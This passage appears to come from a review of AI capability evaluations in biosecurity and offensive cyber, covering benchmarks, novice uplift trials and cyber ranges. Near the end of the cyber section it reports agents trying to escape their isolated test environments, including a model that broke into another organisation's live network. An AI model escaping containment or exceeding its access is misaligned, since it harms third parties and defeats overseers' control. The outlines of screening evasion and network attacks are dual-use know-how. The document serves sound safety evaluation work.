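Search access also affects the comparison. VCT's virologists could use the internet, whereas Reflection AI gave its models no tools. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) found that tools raised the scores of every model family it compared on ProtocolQA2, the 125-question successor to ProtocolQA. Gemini 3 Pro reached 62.0% with tools.

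A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Sivakumar and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every task. Counting only the best attempt would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 59% to about 75%, although a user without the marking scheme could not always tell which attempt was best. A human baseline likewise depends on how long the experts had and how hard they tried.

### Answering questions and doing experiments

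The main objection to all these tests is that explaining a failed experiment doesn't require the manual skill to carry one out. Ho and Berg call this skill somatic tacit knowledge. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks simplify laboratory work, and Reflection AI notes that VCT does not directly assess whether anyone could complete the work or whether they would do it better with a model's help.

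Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the point. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles to making a pathogen, and much tacit knowledge isn't manual. For example, a person can learn what a contaminated culture looks like from a picture and an explanation. High scores on troubleshooting tests should therefore worry someone who had counted on tacit knowledge in general to keep amateurs out, but they provide little evidence about manual skill.

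A related objection is that only someone with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio accepts this to some degree. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that VCT covers the problems virologists think a person is most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. This is a reasonable answer, but a VCT question gives the model a competent account of what went wrong, often with a useful image. A beginner might omit the one detail that matters or photograph the wrong thing. A model could make up for some of this by asking good follow-up questions, but a test with a single question and answer can't show whether it would.

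Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reported that SecureBio had also validated AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. This is better evidence than a correct answer on a test, because an experiment can fail for reasons that no question writer thought of. It does not show how much a model would help a beginner, since a protocol that works for a trained scientist may fail for someone with less practice.

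## Testing whether AI helps people and agents carry out biological work

Evaluators go beyond question-and-answer tests by having a model do biological work itself, or by giving it to people and measuring what they achieve with it. A model can do some molecular biology alone, because designing DNA sequences and programming laboratory robots are done on a computer. Testers still need people for most work at the bench. An uplift study compares people who have AI help with people who don't.

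### Agents that design DNA and program robots

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks. The first is to design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. The second is to disguise a sequence so that DNA suppliers' screening doesn't recognise it, which could help someone order hazardous material. The third is to write a program for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

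The agents have a command line and Python with biology packages. For the robot task, they can also run their program in a simulator before submitting it. Software checks each submission against fixed criteria, such as whether the pieces assemble into the target sequence, and gives partial credit for each criterion met. Each model attempted each task ten times.

For the expert baseline, the team recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology work and two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and worked 175 hours in total.

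| Task | Experts, average (%) | Models, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33 | 70–100 |
| Evading screening | 22 | 39–78 |
| Programming a robot | 20 | 51–100 |

Every model that answered beat the median expert, but on the DNA design task the median expert scored roughly zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% on that task and ranked above 58% of the experts, while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and ranked above 92%. Together with the experts' average and its standard error, those ranks imply that one of the twelve experts got full marks, four scored about 75%, and seven scored zero or close to it. Biologists with this much training probably failed more because of the code than the biology. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, and they acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated design program instead of writing a script. The results are good evidence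 that agents can do these jobs, but much weaker evidence that they do them better than experts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no scores on the screening task, the closest of the three tasks to misuse, because they refused every attempt and refused attempts aren't scored. They refused even though the prompt concealed the task's purpose. The test therefore doesn't show what these models could do if someone got past their safeguards.

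The team also ran the robot task on a real machine, using OpenAI's o4-mini. A person set out the materials, gave the model photographs of the robot's deck, and passed error messages back until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it saw every error message, whereas agents in the simulator did not always check their work. Three runs of a standard procedure are a small sample, but they show that a model's program can work outside a simulator.

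### Agents that operate specialist design tools

Biologists also use specialist programs, many of them AI models trained on biological data, to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. Running these programs usually takes expertise, so an agent that could run them for a novice would remove an obstacle to misuse.

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) first tested whether seven models could pick a suitable program, an early step in carrying out biological work. Of the 61 questions, 32 asked which program performs a given function, and 29 described a design goal with some potential for harm. The agents could search the web, and they answered each question twice, once by choosing from 53 programs and once without a list. Many models scored around 80% on the function questions in both formats. All of them did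 worse on the design goals, including models that rarely refused. The two sets contain different questions, so the added context may not explain the whole drop.

The agents then had to operate two programs, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. This meant navigating each program's code, obtaining the right data and running the calculation. Language models graded each attempt against a list of steps. Most agents completed the tasks only on some attempts, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict which instructions would work.

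Lee and colleagues graded the workflow but did not check whether any designed protein would function. They compared the agents with an answer key and a rubric, not with people. Their results suggest that agents make these programs more accessible to novices, but do not show by how much.

Agents seem weaker at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in which agents choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five agents tested, met 40.8% of the criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent may have lost marks for a reasonable alternative.

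### Novices with AI at a computer

An agent's score doesn't show what a person could do with the same model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and knew Python. Each usually did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

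All participants could search the web. The AI group could also consult several models and compare their answers. These models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The study used eight sets of tasks. Five were biology question sets: VCT, HPCT, LAB-Bench, World Class Biology and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The other three were the multidisciplinary Humanity's Last Exam, tasks from ABC-Bench, and a long virology design exercise.

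AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

Novices with AI outscored novices without it on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 5.1%, and 41.3% on HPCT, compared with 10.4%. On the eighth, the virology exercise, the AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for that exercise, so there was less for AI to find.

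Four of the sets had an expert baseline, and novices with AI beat it on three, including VCT (22.2%) and HPCT (31.0%). Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Novices with AI can therefore outscore unaided experts on written problems, but the study can't show how well experts would do with AI.

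Models working alone usually outscored the novices who were using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the AI-assisted novices' score. The novices may have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so this is weak evidence that the novices added anything.

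The results on the six question sets come from only ten people, although each answered many questions. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The gap on most sets is so large that neither problem is likely to account for all of it.

### Novices with AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block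 dangerous biology.

The study had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own equipment and materials. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

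| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 16 |
| Producing the virus | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the novices' chance of success to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raised it to about 2.6 times as much.

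Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The team designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the registered endpoint.

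The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate, to about 12%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used models of the same generation, so the models' age can't explain why AI helped so much more in one than in the other. Their age does matter when comparing the results with newer benchmark scores, because newer models were already available when both studies came out in February 2026.

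The most obvious difference is the physical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. But the models also gave bad advice on parts of the job that need no manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested extra pieces, and 27 of the 60 later used a wrong combination. Four more used the wrong method.

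That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Dividing by the original 56 gives 21%, which makes the bench work look much harder than it was. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces. Even so, lack of manual skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial could show more uplift.

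Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Without AI, 55% of novices managed to grow cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but far fewer could assemble DNA or produce the virus.

The user's skill matters too. Experts wrote VCT's questions, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to describe the problem unaided and then recognise a bad answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practice with AI might have helped, although the people who used it most did no better at growing cells.

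The endpoints also differ, because Zhang and colleagues counted each correct answer, while the trial's main endpoint required success at three tasks. That endpoint doesn't capture help with the early steps if people fail at a later step.

The computer-based study is strong evidence that AI gives novices more than a search engine does, but it can't show that they could make anything. The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks in eight weeks, because a ratio of three lies outside its confidence interval. The trial can't rule out a rise from 6.6% to 17%, which could be serious if many people tried, or a dangerous capability in later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

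### Whether uplift studies should be routine

Many thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which question sets don't measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore want uplift studies to become standard practice, and recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-only results show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues had such results for most of their tasks, but a laboratory trial can't easily get them because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

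Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone.

They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as *U* = 5, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. The ratio *U* becomes unstable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, *U* is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. But if 1% of unaided novices could do a task, there would still be a 47% chance that none of 76 succeeded, and a single lucky success in the AI group would then look like a new capability.

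*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which draws on a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than pursue statistical power. Such descriptions are valuable, as in Active Site's trial, where only transcripts and notebooks revealed the bad advice. But a developer who wants to rule out a capability needs an upper limit on the effect, which only a large enough study can provide.

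Cost is a weaker objection to such trials than it may appear, because question sets can also be expensive. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A question set is cheaper per use because developers can rerun it on every new model, but it often becomes too easy within months. Staff were harder to find than money, as the trial took four people more than a year.

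Delay is a more serious problem, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the releases in between. This would work only if a developer could strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it would not help with open-weight models.

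Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it would be faster to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would require enough past trials to establish how scores relate to uplift. It would also assume that scores predict uplift, which Active Site's trial called into question because the models it tested did well on biology benchmarks but helped novices little.

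Studies can also compare people using an older model with people using a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this in AI research. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This design measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much it helps compared with using no AI.

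Ethical constraints limit how closely any trial can resemble the harm. Active Site's trial, which an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved, used low-risk materials and a virus that cannot replicate. This made the work safer but less like making a weapon. Participants also had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up. According to the METR article, trials with experts would be even harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to score, and dual-use work needs closer oversight.

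## From hacking puzzles to simulated network attacks

Ethical limits constrain cyber tests much less than they constrain laboratory trials. A tester can build a vulnerable computer system, let a model break into it and delete it afterwards. It is harder to make the system resemble the ones attackers face.

### How a puzzle works

In a CTF, the player has to find a hidden string called the flag. The player gets a short description, usually some files, and often the address of a program running on another machine. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which the player must get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. The files include a copy of the site's code, which reveals a username and password and contains a mistake in how the site checks one-time passwords. The copy has a dummy flag, and only the running site has the real one, so the player has to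 carry out the break-in as well as understand it.

The scoring program checks only the flag, so an unexpected solution counts as much as the intended one. But a player who almost succeeds scores zero, the same as one who made no progress. Zhang, Perry and colleagues therefore also broke their puzzles into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. On the login puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly. It named the wrong file for the flaw in the password check but still found the flag.

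### School puzzles and professional competitions

InterCode-CTF, released in 2023, is a set of 100 high-school hacking puzzles that took its creators an average of 3.5 minutes each to solve, according to Zhang, Perry and colleagues. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the original tests, and in March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it attempted. In September 2024, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported a score of 81 out of 85 (95%) and declared the set saturated.

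Much of the final rise came from better scaffolds. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the puzzles in one attempt and 50% in ten. It reached 83% once the researchers had it reason before each action, showed it more of its own history and installed more tools. They got to 95% by allowing more actions and having a second model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through. These gains show that DeepMind's 29% for Gemini 1.0 was weak evidence of a limit on models' hacking ability, though nobody can say how far a better scaffold would have raised the score of that different model.

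The 95% is slightly inflated. The researchers dropped 15 puzzles, mostly because they depended on web resources that were no longer available, while EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 85% of the rest. Agents also occasionally submitted the flag from a different puzzle, so some flags had probably leaked into training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles may just have been easy. But memorised flags can't easily explain why the same model did so much better with a better scaffold.

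Cybench, published in August 2024, was meant to last longer. It has 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Organisers usually rate a puzzle's difficulty with points they assign in advance, but Zhang, Perry and colleagues used the fastest human team's solving time, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Eight models each got one attempt at each puzzle, with up to 15 actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven puzzles (17.5%). Without the smaller questions as hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Of the puzzles that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model.

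The fastest team's time is therefore a good guide to which puzzles models will find hard. It is less useful as an expert baseline, since a typical professional would take longer than the fastest of many teams. It also depends on who entered, which makes times from different competitions difficult to compare.

Cybench became a common industry benchmark. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, cites it in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* as the first clear public sign of rising ability. By the end of 2025, Armadin, a company that probes clients' defences with AI agents, considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated". Its co-founder David Slater told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, that the company's agents had surpassed all of these benchmarks within four weeks. Those agents had extra training and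 help from human experts, and Slater gave no score for Cybench itself, so his account is better evidence about the benchmarks than about any ordinary model.

In a RAND study, people attempting CTFs with AI assistance did not do significantly better than people without it, and they almost never solved the harder ones. RAND later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that it solved each puzzle in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled programs. An uplift study that tests people chatting with a model can therefore understate the danger once agents can do the whole job.

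### The AI Security Institute's four levels

The AI Security Institute sorts its own CTFs into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level.

The institute also uses a suite of self-contained hacking tasks to track how long a task models can complete. Six would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a fairly small token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth once the institute removed the token limit, so the suite could no longer measure the upper limit of either model's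 ability.

### Attacks that take many steps

Even an expert-level CTF usually tests one skill, and the player knows that a flaw exists. An intruder in a company network has to work out which machines are there, which are worth attacking, and which accounts give access to them. Information from one machine may only become useful hours later on another. The intruder also has to notice when an approach is failing and go back.

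Small errors add up over such an attack. An agent that completed each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real agents can often retry, but they can also waste most of their budget on a dead end, which is less likely in a short puzzle.

A cyber range tests these abilities with a simulated network. For the first ranges AISI used, experts built the machines and services and arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain. In these ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as forming nine milestones, with stages that include reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement (moving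 from one machine to another). The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The agent works through a standard scaffold with common security tools, and software condenses the agent's history when it grows too long for the model to process.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three finished attempts raise Mythos Preview's average considerably, and its other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average. The gap between the two models therefore looks different depending on whether it is measured by average steps or completions, and completions matter more if the harm comes only at the end.

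GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, although ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came earlier in the chain, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Any range with a fixed sequence has this weakness, since a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

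Neither range had software to block attacks or staff watching for intruders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, one alarm might lead someone to disconnect the machine the attacker was using. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It also expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

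### Zero Energy, a better-protected range

The institute spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own route through a network where the builders had not planted one. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its protections, which include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The company's office, management and research systems are in separate parts of the network. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research part, with no guidance beyond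 that goal.

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had seen none of this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

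| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

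Zero Energy went from unsolved to fully solved with no model in between, so success rates don't distinguish the two models that solved it, but time and cost do. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures also matter for judging the danger, because they suggest how many networks an attacker could afford to target.

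The range was easier than its designers intended. A router configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real networks have such mistakes too, and exploiting one takes skill, but the result is weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

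Zero Energy is also unlike most companies' networks, which are larger, rely on cloud services, and have real users and old equipment. Some of these differences could help an attacker. Most importantly, no person or AI system investigated the monitoring software's automatic warnings or responded to the intrusion. An agent that needs 15 hours gives a security team a long time to notice it. The result is strong evidence that models can defeat good security design when nobody responds. According to Constantin, the institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

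The US Department of Energy deals differently with ranges that are too hard or too easy. Its Stormbreaker system, offered to critical infrastructure operators among others, can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department says this reveals the limit of the model's ability. A range with a fixed difficulty can reveal that limit only if it falls within the difficulty the range covers.

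### Real systems and adjustable difficulty

In June 2026 Irregular released *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that replaces simulated targets with real phones, databases and other widely used products. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal, and the agent's starting position and tools. The agent has to find its own route, and Irregular plants no flaws. As in a CTF, the agent succeeds by obtaining a hidden string, which a program can check. Irregular also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. For instance, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of an agent that should only have access to the browser, the agent has probably got past a barrier.

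When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard it is or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how closely researchers have already examined it, then sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It revises its estimates after seeing what models can do. Difficulty also changes as companies fix flaws and techniques become public, so Irregular compares only models it tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

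Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark clearly separates the two and leaves room for better models to score higher. The difficulty ratings look less reliable, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. The results are therefore better evidence of overall improvement than of the level of difficulty a model has reached.

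Irregular has a separate test of multi-stage attacks, CyScenarioBench, in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On well-defined tasks in simulated networks, GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. As with AISI's tests, the longer tasks showed an improvement that the shorter ones left little room for.

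In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen ran a similar comparison on a live network, dividing an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network. According to Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026), only Claude Mythos completed the attack at first, but a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the 18 models. The first ranking had therefore depended heavily on the scaffold, much as InterCode-CTF scores had two years earlier.

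More realistic tests also create a risk, because a model that can break into networks may escape the test. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had tried to get from their isolated environment into the cloud systems running it. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

### Adding a defender

Attacking a monitored network also requires avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks compared with 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. FrontierCyber keeps many of the defences built into real products, but when Irregular introduced it, a penalty for setting off alarms was only a possible extension.

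Some researchers have added an active defender to the range. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI defenders act during the attack, and in one set of tests each of two defending models kept the attacker from capturing any flags. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender could close off connections and change the network's rules. Alias Robotics promotes such defences, so it has an interest in the result, but the effect is plausible because an agent's plan can fail when the network changes mid-attack.

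These defenders may have had an easier job than real ones. A defender can shut down a service in a range without disrupting employees or customers, while a company's security team has to weigh that disruption. The attacker's score also depends on the defender. A model that fails against a strong AI defender might succeed against a small company with no security staff, so testers would need to use the same defender when comparing models and choose one that resembles the organisations they are worried about.

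## Testing discovery of flaws in real software

An attack on a network usually exploits a software flaw, and in most cyber ranges the builders put the flaw there. Testers can also use real programs. They can ask a model to reproduce a reported flaw, which means triggering it to show that it exists, or to find a zero-day, which is a flaw the program's developers don't know about.

Tests that use known flaws are easy to mark because the tester already has the answer, but the model may have seen it in training. Reported flaws usually have a public description and a fix in the program's code, and sometimes an article explaining both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this as a main reason for Anthropic's move to zero-days, which are flaws nobody has yet reported and so a model can't recall them. Mythos Preview had also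 mostly saturated the company's existing benchmarks.

### Reproducing known flaws

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, taken from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. All were published there between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and had severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. For each flaw, the team set up a working copy of the vulnerable application and attacked it themselves to prove that the task could be solved. This typically took 5 to 24 hours per flaw.

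The agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as taking the site offline, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as the administrator. A grading program that runs beside the application checks whether the agent achieved any of them. In the "one-day" setting, the agent also gets the public description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it has to find the flaw itself. These flaws aren't true zero-days, because their descriptions have been public since 2024.

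With five attempts per flaw, the best agents of early 2025 succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws when they had the description and 10% when they didn't. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version of CVE-Bench. Auditors later found problems with how that version judged success, and two revisions have since tightened the criteria. A stricter grader might reject some of the model's successes, but it is unlikely to reject enough to explain a rise from about 10% to 90%.

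*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs and records what makes them fail. The agent receives the program's code from before the flaw was fixed, a copy it can run, and a short description of the flaw's approximate location and cause. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try repeatedly and see the result each time.

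Wang and colleagues check each submitted input by running it on the program from before and after the repair. Both versions contain sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The input must crash only the unrepaired version. If it crashes both, the agent has probably hit a different flaw from the one in the description.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, at 17.9%. On a subset of 300 flaws, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

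Memory seems to explain little of the early scores. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but the newer group contained only 142 flaws, too few to exclude a moderate effect. The result also comes from models that failed most of the test, and does not show how much memory contributes to the far higher scores of 2026.

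CyberGym can also withhold the flaw's description, which makes the task closer to discovery. Without the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. It also found five of the 142 newer flaws, which it could not have read about, again a rate of 3.5%.

CyberGym covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and it requires agents only to trigger a crash. Turning a crash into control of a machine is a separate and often harder task. CVE-Bench requires a successful attack but covers only 40 flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also used 40 real flaws, from 31 projects, and measured what agents achieved as attackers and defenders in dollars, based on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Unlike a plain count, dollar values partly reflect how serious each flaw is, though a reward is only a rough guide to the damage an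 attacker could do.

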